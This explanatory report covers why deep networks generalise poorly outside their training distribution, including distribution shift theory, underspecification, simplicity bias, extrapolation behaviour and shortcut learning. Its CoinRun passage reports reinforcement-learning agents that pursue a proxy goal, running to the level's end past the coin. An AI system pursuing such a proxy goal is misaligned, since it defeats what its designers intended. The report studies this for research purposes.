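# Why deep learning generalises poorly outside its training distribution, and whether more data or better priors can fix it

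## What it means to leave the training distribution

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. A neural network is a long formula that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the object in it. Engineers collect many examples labelled with the right answers, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers in the formula until its outputs match those answers, so nobody has to write the rule for recognising the object by hand. A network *generalises* when it also gives right answers for inputs outside those examples.

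Networks often generalise very well to new inputs from the same source as the training examples, and much worse to inputs from elsewhere. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) gives the example of a hospital that installs a new MRI scanner. The scanner's calibration and settings make its images slightly different from those of other scanners, and software that learned to mark abnormalities on the older images fails on the new ones. Researchers call inputs *out-of-distribution* (OOD) when they come from a different process than the training examples did. Some researchers expect more varied training data to solve the problem, while others think the learner has to start from better assumptions.

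### Training, testing and the usual guarantee

A network's adjustable numbers are its *parameters*, and a large network has billions of them. Training needs a *loss*, a score for how wrong an output is. Gradient descent calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each parameter would lower the average loss on the training examples. It then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. To check the result, engineers measure the network's error on examples kept out of training.

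The *training distribution* is the process that produced the training examples, described as probabilities over inputs and answers. If the held-out examples are drawn independently from that process, a model's error rate on a large batch of them will be close to its error rate over everything the process could produce, just as a large random poll comes close to the opinion of the whole population.

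There is also a guarantee that starts from the training examples themselves. Suppose a learner chooses among M possible rules after seeing n examples. Kouw and Loog give the standard result: with probability at least 1 − δ, the true error exceeds the error on the examples by no more than

√( (ln M + ln(2/δ)) / 2n ).

For a million rules, ten thousand examples and 95% confidence, this comes to about three percentage points. With a million examples, it falls to about 0.3 points. A network has infinitely many possible settings, so theorists replace ln M with another measure of the learner's flexibility, but the argument is otherwise similar.

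The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a sample is likely to be from the average of the process that produced it. The inequality doesn't cover any other process, so the guarantee no longer holds when the hospital changes scanners. Another million images from the old scanners would only give a more exact estimate of the error on those scanners.

### How a distribution can change

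*Distribution shift* is any difference between the training distribution and the distribution of data a system receives in use. Three simple cases have their own names.

In *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same. Kouw and Loog give the example of a survey in a city's main square that asks whether the city is overpopulated. People who live in the crowded centre tend to say yes, and people further out tend to say no. The survey reaches too many people from the centre, so it overstates how many residents think the city is overpopulated, even though every answer is honest.

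In *label shift*, the proportions of the labels change, but the inputs that go with each label look the same. For example, if a factory improves its maintenance, fewer of its machines will be faulty, but a faulty machine will sound the same as before. An alarm trained on the old proportions will now report faults too often.

*Concept shift* is a change in the correct answer for the same input. A hospital might predict from age and general health which flu patients will develop complications, and its doctors might later broaden their definition of a complication. Some of the correct predictions would then be different, even though the patients are the same as before.

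Statisticians can sometimes correct for covariate shift by weighting each training example by how much more common it is in the new distribution than in the old. If a survey reached too few suburban residents, for example, each one would count as several. The correction breaks down where the old data are sparse. Kouw and Loog give an example in which the old and new inputs follow bell curves with the same centre, and the old variance is 1. Once the new variance passes 2, the variance of the weights becomes infinite, and in practice a single example can outweigh all the rest. If the survey reached no suburban residents, there are none to weight. Concept shift is harder to handle because detecting or correcting it requires new examples with the new answers.

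### A limit on the error after a shift

Is there any guarantee that survives a shift? Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known one. Their running example is a spam filter that learns from the mail of existing users and then goes to work for a new user. Leaving out a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the samples grow, the result is:

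error on the new distribution ≤ error on the training distribution + ½ d + λ.

The error on the training distribution is the ordinary one, which a held-out test measures.

The divergence d measures how different the old and new mail are for this kind of learner. Two rules that the learner could have chosen may disagree about messages more often on one body of mail than on the other. The divergence is twice the largest such difference in rate, across all pairs of rules. Estimating it requires only unlabelled messages from each source. Engineers can approximate it by training a classifier to tell old mail from new. The better the classifier does, the larger the divergence.

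The last term, λ, is the error on the old mail plus the error on the new mail for the single rule that makes this sum smallest. If the new user treats as spam the newsletters that everyone else wants to read, no single rule works well for both, and λ is large.

The proof compares the trained filter with the best joint rule. On the new mail, the filter's error is at most the joint rule's error plus the rate at which the two disagree. By the definition of d, that rate is at most ½d higher than on the old mail. On the old mail, the two rules cannot disagree more often than the sum of their errors, because wherever they disagree, one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound. For example, a filter with 3% error on the old mail, a ½d of 5% and a λ of 2% will misclassify at most 10% of the new user's mail.

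The formula gives only an upper limit on the error, and for a flexible learner that limit can be useless. When the learner's possible rules are rich enough to separate the two sources perfectly, ½ d reaches 1 and the formula allows an error of 100%. Large neural networks are very flexible, so a small but consistent difference between two scanners may be enough for them to separate the images perfectly. The network might still do well on the new images, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

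λ is the more serious gap. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), measuring it usually takes at least some labelled examples from the new distribution, which are exactly what is missing. One might hope to get by with the other two terms, and many engineers have tried: they train a network so that its internal description of the inputs looks the same for both sources while its error on the old source stays low. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, built a small example in which this goes as badly as it can.

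In their example, each input is a number. Old inputs lie between −1 and 0, and the right answer is "yes" for the upper half of that range. New inputs lie between 1 and 2, and the right answer is "yes" for the lower half. A single rule, "yes between −½ and 1½", gets everything right on both. Adding 1 to every old input and subtracting 1 from every new one makes both fill the range from 0 to 1, so the divergence between them is zero. But "yes" is now correct for the upper half of the old inputs and the lower half of the new ones, so a rule that is perfect on the old inputs is wrong about every new one. The shift raised λ from 0 to 1, and nobody could have detected this from the old labels and the unlabelled new inputs. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) likewise concludes, in general terms, that success after a shift often depends entirely on assumptions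 about things nobody can observe.

### Coverage and priors

In this report, *coverage* means how much of the range of possible inputs lies close to a training example. A *prior*, or inductive bias, is whatever makes a learner favour one rule over another when both fit the data. Some priors are deliberate, such as a design that treats an object the same way wherever it appears in a picture. Others are side effects of the architecture or of gradient descent.

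Every learner needs a prior. Suppose objects have ten yes-or-no properties, which makes 1,024 possible objects, each with one of two possible labels, and a learner has seen the right label for 1,000 of them. The remaining 24 can be labelled in about 16.8 million ways, all consistent with the data. Averaged over all of them, any method of guessing gets half of the 24 right. This is the "no free lunch" result. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) proves a general version, which says that for any two learning methods, the first does better on unseen inputs in as many possible worlds as the second does. This holds even if one method picks the rule that performs best on held-out data and the other picks the worst. The result is consistent with the square-root formula above, which only keeps the error on the examples close to the true error. When labels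 are random, a learner with few rules to choose from has high error on both.

This does not prove that general-purpose learning is hopeless, because the averaging gives equal weight to every possible labelling, and almost all of those are patternless. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces the data, and showed that the labels in real datasets compress far more than random labels would. Neural networks are also biased towards simple patterns, even before training. Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables of airline delays and advertising clicks into images, fed them to networks designed for photographs, and found that the networks still generalised. A broad preference for simplicity is therefore a prior that helps in many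 fields. They distinguish this from the OOD problem, though. A preference that works well on average over real tasks can still lead to the wrong rule for inputs unlike any in training.

### Interpolation and extrapolation

People often describe the OOD problem by saying that networks interpolate well and extrapolate badly. *Interpolation* means answering for inputs that lie between the training examples, and *extrapolation* means answering for inputs beyond them. The boundary between the two is obvious with a single variable but needs a definition when the input has thousands of pixels. The usual one is the *convex hull* of the training points, which in two dimensions is the shape a rubber band makes when stretched around them all.

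Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued that on this definition networks practically never interpolate. They started from a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, which shows that a new point is likely to fall inside the hull of the old ones only if there are more than roughly 2^(d/2)/d old points. In 100 dimensions that is about eleven trillion, and a small photograph has thousands of dimensions. Real images are far from random, so they also tested standard image collections, along with the 512 numbers a trained network uses to describe an image internally. When they used ten of those numbers, chosen at random, 90% of test images from the large collection ImageNet fell inside the hull of the training images. With twenty numbers it was 26%, and with thirty it was 1%. Networks classify these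 test images well, so Balestriero and colleagues concluded that being outside the hull has little to do with failing.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) notes that most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies near its surface, so a new input tends to fall outside the convex hull of the training data even when the distribution has not shifted.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputed half of this. He compressed the activity of a network's last hidden layer to find how many dimensions it effectively used. It used few, and better networks used even fewer. Most test points fell inside the hull in this smaller space, but he too found that whether a point was inside the hull was not the relevant criterion.

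The hull is therefore a poor guide, but the everyday distinction between inside and outside the training range still holds for a meaningful variable such as size. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, trained image generators from scratch to draw circles of a requested radius, using every whole number from 5 to 20 pixels. The generators drew the right size 96.8% of the time for radii in between, such as 12.5, but only 51.5% of the time for radii outside the range. They succeeded at 24 pixels and failed from 27 upwards. Raising the number of training images from 10,000 to 80,000 made no difference beyond noise, because the extra images showed the same sixteen sizes. Changing the prior while holding the data fixed did make a difference. The 51.5% came from giving the network the radius in a format that keeps larger numbers larger,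 whereas a common alternative based on sine waves gave 7.1%. These were small models drawing simple shapes, and even the better format extended the range by only a few pixels.

### Ten attributes with ten values each

Much of the dispute over data and priors depends on how many of the possible inputs a training set can cover. Suppose objects have ten attributes, such as colour, size and shape, and each can take ten values. There are then 10^10, or ten billion, possible objects. A million different training examples would cover one in ten thousand of them, and a billion would cover a tenth.

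If the right answer is a sum of ten contributions, one from each attribute, and the learner assumes this, it has only a hundred values to learn, ten for each attribute. A hundred random examples would have a more than 99% chance of including every attribute value at least once, and about that many examples could be enough to determine all the contributions. The learner could then work out the right answer for the rest of the ten billion objects without having seen them.

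Several theorems make this precise. In *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, Dong and Ma (2022) proved that models which add up a separate function of each attribute extrapolate to new combinations of attributes, provided that each attribute's own distribution stays roughly the same and the attributes are not too strongly correlated in training. They also note that without some assumption of this kind, even a two-layer network has no guarantee beyond its training range. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (2025) proves that when tasks consist of T steps with D options at each step, a suitable learner needs only about D × ln(100DT) training tasks, with enough examples of each. With ten steps and ten options, that is 93 of the ten billion possible tasks.

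All of this depends on the attributes being separable. If a red cap marks a poisonous mushroom on one kind of stem and a harmless one on another, a learner that scores cap and stem separately will misclassify some mushrooms no matter how many it trains on.

An ordinary network may not treat attributes separately even when it could. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained a standard image network on pairs of attributes with three values each, showing it six of the nine combinations. It was nearly perfect on those six, but on the other three its accuracy at recognising handwritten digits fell by about 78%. In a harder test, where each value appeared in only one combination, accuracy still dropped by 60 to 80% with four times as many images. This is expected, because if every 3 is red, more red 3s cannot show whether shape or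 colour makes it a 3. Greater variety did help. Once training included more than about three quarters of the possible combinations, the network's internal representations became close to a sum of one part per attribute, and accuracy on unseen combinations mostly passed 90%. Uselis and colleagues also proved that if the sum were exact, two combinations per value would be enough.

Proponents of more data argue that training should widen until most of what a system meets in use is close to something it has seen. They also expect enough variety to teach a network which attributes to treat separately. Proponents of better priors argue that there will always be more combinations of attributes than the examples can cover, so the learner must start with the right assumptions or acquire them from far less data than networks now need.

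## What a network does where it has no data

Suppose a network learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs whose top-left pixel always happens to be red, and is then given a photograph where that pixel is yellow. One rule that fits all the training photographs is to answer "cat" for cats and "dog" for dogs. Another is to do this when the pixel is red and swap the answers when it is yellow. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) points out that a network can represent these two rules almost equally easily, even though they give opposite answers for every photograph with a yellow pixel.

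The guarantees in the previous section do not rule out the swapping rule, though nobody expects a real network to learn it. The square-root formula covers only pictures with a red pixel, and the bound for shifted data is useless here because the corner pixel perfectly separates the old pictures from the new ones.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the same puzzle in 1946. In Aaronson and colleagues' version, "grue" means green until January 1, 2030, and blue after that. Every emerald examined so far supports "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue" equally well. The natural reason to prefer "green" is that it is simpler, but Goodman answered that this depends on one's vocabulary. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue until 2030, then green) would have to mention the date to define "green".

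### Rules that use few features

Aaronson and colleagues propose that a learner should prefer *sparse* rules, which depend on as few input features as possible. If the features are the kind of animal and the colour of the corner pixel, the ordinary rule depends only on the first, while the swapping rule depends on both. Similarly, "emeralds are green" depends only on the kind of stone, while "emeralds are grue" also depends on the date.

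They then prove when a sparse rule will survive a shift. Suppose inputs have n features and the true rule uses at most k of them. The learner considers only rules that use at most k features, and chooses one that gets every training example right. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error on the new distribution is at most ε, provided that the number of training examples is at least

C × (d + k ln n)/ε × ln(1/(δε)).

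Here C is a constant, and d measures how flexible the rules on k features are. Irrelevant features add little, because n appears inside a logarithm. Going from a thousand features to a million only doubles k ln n.

The theorem's main assumption is that the features used by the true rule or the learned rule have the same joint distribution in the new data as in training. All other features can change in any way. The learner cannot choose the swapping rule if k is 1, but it can if k is 2, and the theorem then gives no guarantee because the pixel has changed. A more general version lets the relevant features shift somewhat. If everything reasonably common in the new data was at least a tenth as common in training, the learner needs a little over ten times as many examples. This version still gives no guarantee when a substantial share of the new data has values of the relevant features that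 never occurred in training.

This deals with Goodman's objection by assuming that the inputs are already meaningful features, which pixels are not. Whether a picture shows a cat depends on thousands of pixels, so a rule that also depends on the corner pixel is hardly less sparse. Aaronson and colleagues therefore prove another version, for rules that depend on a few weighted combinations of the inputs, like those that a network's first layer computes. The number of examples required can then grow in proportion to n instead of its logarithm. They leave open how to find the right combinations in practice.

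They also tried sparsity on 2024 US census data, using a simple statistical model rather than a deep network. They trained the model on Californians to predict who earned more than $50,000, then tested it on 58,797 Texans. A penalty on the model's weights controlled how many of the 711 columns of data it used. With about 100 columns, it was 87.5% accurate on held-out Californians and 86.8% on Texans. With about 700 columns, it was 87.6% accurate in California but only 77.3% in Texas. Testing only in California would have given no reason to prefer the sparser model. The number of columns may not fully explain the drop, though, because most of the drop came after the model was already using about 600 columns. Relaxing the penalty further added few new columns but also let the weights grow.

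### Networks that differ only by chance

*Underspecification* means that many different rules fit the training data equally well. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a standard model of an epidemic. Each infected person initially infects β others per day and stays infectious for D days on average. Early case counts grow at the rate β − 1/D, which is all they reveal about β and D. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does β = 0.45 with D = 4. But infections in the model peak at 30% of the population with the first pair and at 12% with the second, so even exact early counts could not determine which forecast is right.

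To see whether this happens in deep learning, D'Amour and colleagues trained the image network ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times. The runs differed only in their *random seed*, the number that determines chance elements of training such as the starting parameters. The researchers tested all 50 networks on ordinary ImageNet pictures, strongly corrupted copies of those pictures, and ObjectNet, a collection of pictures of familiar objects in unusual settings.

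| Test | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The runs' scores varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones, and a run's score on ordinary pictures did not reliably predict its score on corrupted ones. Networks with similar overall accuracy often made different mistakes. A typical pair gave different answers for 16% of ordinary ImageNet pictures and 51% of ObjectNet pictures.

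However, the networks lost 56 points on average when images were pixelated, while runs with different seeds mostly differed from one another by only a few points. All 50 had learned rules that depended on fine detail. D'Amour and colleagues note that changing the seed explores only a small part of the range of rules that would fit the data. The spread between runs therefore probably understates how much the rules could vary and still fit.

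The same thing happened with a medical system that looks for diabetic eye disease. Ten copies, which differed only in the random start of their final stage of training, varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. In two of the copies, predicted probabilities related to actual rates of disease in nearly the same way on four familiar camera types, but in clearly different ways on the unfamiliar fifth type.

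The spread can be far larger in language. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test. But on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that both the starting parameters and the order of the training examples can change OOD accuracy without affecting ordinary accuracy. The largest difference in OOD accuracy was above 90%.

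More data and larger models seem to reduce this variation in some places. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the probabilities that language models trained with different random seeds gave to the next piece of text (*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*). The models agreed sooner and more reliably on frequent words than on rare ones. After diverging early on, larger models moved back towards agreement, but smaller ones never did.

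### Why networks usually choose simple rules

Many rules can fit the same data, and a network's bias towards simple ones helps to explain why it generalises at all. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) measured this bias directly, using a task small enough to analyse fully. Each input consists of seven yes-or-no values, so there are only 128 possible inputs, but 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) ways to label them.

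Researchers gave a ten-layer network random parameters 100 million times and recorded which labelling it produced each time. The frequency of a labelling estimates its prior probability, which is how likely the network is to produce it before any training. To measure a labelling's complexity, they wrote its 128 labels as a string of zeros and ones and checked how far a compression method could shorten it.

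Individual simple labellings turned up far more often than individual complicated ones. The strength of this preference matters because the number of labellings roughly doubles with each extra bit needed to describe them, so picking one at random, with equal chances, would almost always give a complicated one. In a network with ordinary starting values, each extra bit also roughly halves the probability of a given labelling. The two effects cancel, so each level of complexity is about equally likely.

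Mingard and colleagues weakened the preference for simple labellings by drawing the starting parameters from a range eight times as wide. The simplest labellings were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average one, but this no longer made up for the huge number of complicated ones. They then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks got all 64 right. When the true labelling was simple, the networks with the ordinary preference made clearly fewer errors on the other 64 inputs than those with the weakened one. Both kinds did badly when the true labelling was very complicated.

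Mingard and colleagues could also predict roughly how complex the trained networks' rules would be by multiplying the prior probability of each level of complexity by the chance that the most accurate rules at that level would fit all the training examples. Which of the fitting rules a network learns therefore seems to depend largely on how common each rule was before training. Among networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs, those with a weaker bias towards simplicity also generalised worse. This difference shrank when the researchers made the target more complex by corrupting a quarter or half of the digits' labels.

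These experiments explain why networks generalise to held-out inputs, but they do not test a distribution shift. They also suggest when a bias towards simple rules will do harm. *Neural Redshift* (2024) tested networks on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. On the harder versions, a standard network could fit the training examples perfectly and still fail on new ones, because it was biased towards rules that were too simple. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) found the usual bias close to ideal for classifying images but inadequate for some tasks involving tables of data, numerical predictions and algorithms. A simple rule can also depend on the wrong cue, as the next section shows.

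### Straight lines beyond the data

Many networks are built from *ReLUs* (rectified linear units). A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. With a single input, its graph is flat on one side of a bend and slopes on the other. Adding many such graphs gives a chain of straight pieces. With enough bends, the chain can follow a curve closely.

A ReLU network has a finite number of bends, so its output must eventually become a straight line. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, showed that this happens almost as soon as the input leaves the training range. They trained ReLU networks on various curved functions and fitted straight lines to the networks' predictions outside that range, along directions leading away from the origin. The lines accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the predictions. Xu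 and colleagues also proved that the slope approaches a constant in an idealised network with two layers, infinite width and infinitely small training steps. The gap between the slope and that constant shrinks in proportion to one over the distance from the origin.

Take a network that has learned y = x² from examples between −1 and 1. The curve's slope at x = 1 is 2, so if the network continues at that slope, its prediction beyond the data is

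y = 1 + 2(x − 1) = 2x − 1.

The line gives 5 at x = 3, where the true answer is 9, and 19 at x = 10, where the true answer is 100. A million more examples between −1 and 1 would make the slope at the edge more accurate but would not make the line curve upwards.

Xu and colleagues found that ReLU networks also failed to extrapolate cosines and square roots. The networks extrapolated linear functions well, but only if the training data extended in every direction from the origin. When one input stayed fixed during training, or some inputs took only negative values, the errors outside the training range were much larger. Networks with other kinds of unit extrapolate differently. For example, a two-layer network whose units square their inputs can extrapolate x², which is one reason to design architectures around the task.

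### Drift towards a constant answer

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that with images and text, a network's predictions usually move closer to one constant answer as new data becomes easier to tell from the training data. Straight-line extrapolation would suggest that they become more extreme instead. The researchers trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on blurred photographs, sketches, images from other countries and other shifted data.

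That constant answer was usually close to the best one a network could give without using the input. For a classifier, the best such answer gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training examples, so ten equally common classes get 10% each. For a network that predicts a number and is scored on squared error, it is the average of the training answers.

To find out why, Kang and colleagues measured the signals inside the networks. Training tunes each layer's weights to patterns in the training data. Unfamiliar inputs produce patterns that match the weights less well, so the signal shrinks as it passes through the later layers. The output then comes mostly from *biases*, constants the network adds at each layer whatever the input is. Kang and colleagues calculated the output from these constants alone and found that it closely matched the best constant answer.

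This can make a system cautious if its designers choose the training objective well. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each of its options, which were to name a picture's class or decline to answer. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4 and declining scored 0. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points on average, so a network that ignored the picture should predict −3.5 for every class and 0 for declining. As the pictures became noisier, the network's predictions moved towards these values and it declined more often. An ordinary classifier, trained only to name the correct class, almost never declined.

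### Confidence on strange inputs

How can outputs both grow without limit and shrink towards a constant? The two results describe different ways of being strange. Xu and colleagues follow an input as it gets larger in a fixed direction. Kang and colleagues mostly study inputs whose size is limited but whose pattern is unfamiliar. Their mathematical analysis uses ReLU networks without biases, except for a single constant added at the end in one part. In such a network, doubling every input value doubles the output, apart from that constant. The output therefore equals

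constant + size of the input × slope in that direction.

For an unfamiliar pattern, the slope tends to be small, so the constant mostly determines the output. If the pattern's values grow large enough, even a small slope produces an extreme output.

This can make a classifier highly confident about inputs far from its training data. A classifier calculates a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose there are two classes and an unfamiliar input produces a gap of 0.5 between their scores, which gives a confidence of 62%. If every value in that input were twenty times as large, the gap would be 10 and the confidence 99.995%, although the input would be even further from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that ReLU classifiers almost always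 become highly confident when an input is scaled up far enough.

Pixels have a maximum brightness, so their values cannot be scaled up indefinitely. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that this prevents confidence from growing without limit. A price or a laboratory measurement may have no such maximum, so unlimited confidence is a more direct concern there. One remedy is to add an extra class to the classifier. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a suitable one prevents arbitrarily high confidence far from the training data.

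Networks tend to be less confident on strange images, but not always, and the constant answer they fall back on can itself be confident. If 95% of a hospital's training scans were healthy, a network that falls back on the constant will call a strange scan healthy with 95% confidence. Kang and colleagues also found that images deliberately altered to fool a network produced stronger internal signals than ordinary images, and predictions further from the constant.

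Another exception was a network that estimated ages from photographs. When Kang and colleagues blurred the faces, its estimates moved towards the constant, but when they added speckled noise, it predicted higher ages. They suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Outside the training data, a network's answers depend on its defaults. Straight-line extrapolation comes from the architecture, but a link between rough texture and old age would have to come from the training photographs. To predict a network's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, one therefore has to know which defaults it learned in training.

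## How networks learn shortcuts

The age-guessing network's apparent rule about wrinkles is what Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues call a *shortcut* in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). A shortcut gives the right answers on the training examples and on held-out examples from the same source, but not on data from elsewhere. It depends on a *spurious feature*, a property that goes with the right answer in training but doesn't determine it.

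Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated shortcut learning by training a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, every star was in the top right or bottom left, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: look at the shape, count the white pixels (the moons were smaller), or check the location. The network did very well on held-out pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to the level of guessing when location no longer predicted the shape, so it had learned the location rule. People would sort the pictures by shape, but nothing in the training pictures favoured that rule. A different prior would have helped, such as that of a *convolutional* network, which applies the same small filters at every position in a picture and so could not have learned to go by location.

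Animals also learn shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that found their way through a maze by smelling the paint on its walls. The rats had seemed to be using subtle differences in wall colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision.

The best-known medical case is a network that learned to detect pneumonia from the chest X-rays of several hospitals. It did well on new scans from those hospitals but much worse on scans from others. The network had learned to recognise which hospital system a scan came from, for example by a metal token that staff placed in the picture, and pneumonia was far more common at some hospitals than at others. Suppose that 30% of scans from one hospital and 1% from another show pneumonia, and that each hospital contributes the same number of scans. About 97% of the pneumonia cases then come from the first hospital, so a network can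 predict pneumonia quite well by identifying the hospital, without learning much about lungs.

### Why gradient descent takes the shortcut

Gradient descent makes the largest changes to the parameters that lower the loss fastest, so a network soon relies on a spurious feature that is prominent and easy to compute. Once the network gets nearly every training example right with high confidence, the loss is close to zero, and further training does little to make it learn anything else.

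A small example shows how this can happen even when the intended feature would be enough by itself. Suppose a model has to tell cows from camels using two numbers, one for the animal's shape and one for the background. Every cow has shape 1 and background 3 (grass), and every camel has shape −1 and background −3 (sand). The model calculates

score = w₁ × shape + w₂ × background

and converts the score into a probability of "cow", which is 1/(1 + e^(−score)). Both weights start at zero. For a cow, each training step adds to each weight 0.2 × (1 − the probability of the right answer) × the feature's value. Camels produce exactly the same changes, because their features and their label are both reversed.

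| Steps | Weight on shape | Weight on background | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.313 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.195 |
| 100 | 0.53 | 1.59 | 0.005 |

The background always gets three times as much weight as the shape because its values are three times as large. After 100 steps, each further step changes the weights by about 1% as much as the first one did. Without the background, the weight on shape would have reached about 2.9 by then instead of 0.53.

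For a cow on a beach, with shape 1 and background −3, the model's score is 0.53 − 4.77 = −4.24, so it is 98.6% confident that the cow is a camel. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, gives a general rule for models of this kind. When every feature predicts the training labels perfectly, gradient descent ends up weighting each one in proportion to its size. A model with one intended and one spurious feature therefore gets the beach cow right only if the square of the intended feature's size is greater than the square of the spurious one's, and here those squares are 1 and 9.

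If one training picture in a thousand shows a cow on sand or a camel on grass, this model can classify every picture correctly only by relying on shape. It eventually learns to do this through gradient descent, but it needs roughly ten thousand steps to classify these exceptions correctly, compared with a single step for the ordinary pictures.

In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2021) identified this slowness as one of two reasons networks use spurious features they don't need. The other is that a large network can classify most pictures by their background and memorise the few exceptions by incidental details, such as a particular cloud. This often requires smaller weights than classifying every picture by shape, and gradient descent tends towards solutions with small weights.

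In the cow example, the size of a number represents how easily a real network can compute a feature. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of this ease directly in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They stacked a handwritten 0 or 1 on top of a small photograph of a car or a truck, always pairing the same digit with the same vehicle, so either half was enough to give the right answer. After training, replacing the vehicles at random did not change the network's accuracy, but replacing the digits at random reduced it to about 50%, the level of guessing. The network ignored the vehicles because it preferred the simpler rule, a preference that usually helps networks generalise.

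### The agent that ran past the coin

Shortcuts can also determine what a system tries to achieve. In *reinforcement learning*, a system called an agent acts in an environment and receives rewards, and training makes the actions that led to rewards more likely. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts at the left and earns a reward for reaching a coin, which in training was always at the far right.

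The researchers then put the coin elsewhere. The agents still jumped over pits and avoided enemies, but they often ran straight past the coin to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" had earned the same reward in every training level, so the agents could not learn from the reward which one their designers meant. Even tests on unfamiliar levels would have suggested that the agents had learned the game perfectly if the coin had stayed in its usual place.

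When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just a few per cent of the training levels, agents missed it much less often. A small amount of data that breaks a correlation can therefore help where any number of ordinary levels would not, as long as somebody has noticed the correlation.

### Birds on the wrong background

The standard test for shortcuts in image recognition is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The network has to classify each bird as a waterbird, such as a duck or gull, or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds appear against land.

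The pictures fall into four groups, because either kind of bird can appear on either background. *Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on whichever group the network handles worst. Average accuracy can almost completely hide poor accuracy on a small group. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land, so a network could get every such bird wrong and still be right about 99% of the time on a test with the same mix.

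With ordinary training, Sagawa and colleagues' network classified every training picture correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. On new pictures, its average accuracy was about 97%, but it got only 60% of waterbirds on land right, the lowest accuracy for any group. It must therefore have recognised many of the 56 by incidental details, as Nagarajan and colleagues' account would predict.

*Group-robust training* is designed to lower the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. At each step, it gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss. This does little for a network that has memorised its training set, because every group's loss is already low. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a strong penalty on large weights, which makes memorising harder. Worst-group accuracy rose to about 85%, and average accuracy hardly changed. With ordinary training, the same penalty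 lowered worst-group accuracy to about 21%, because the network could no longer memorise the exceptions and relied even more on the background.

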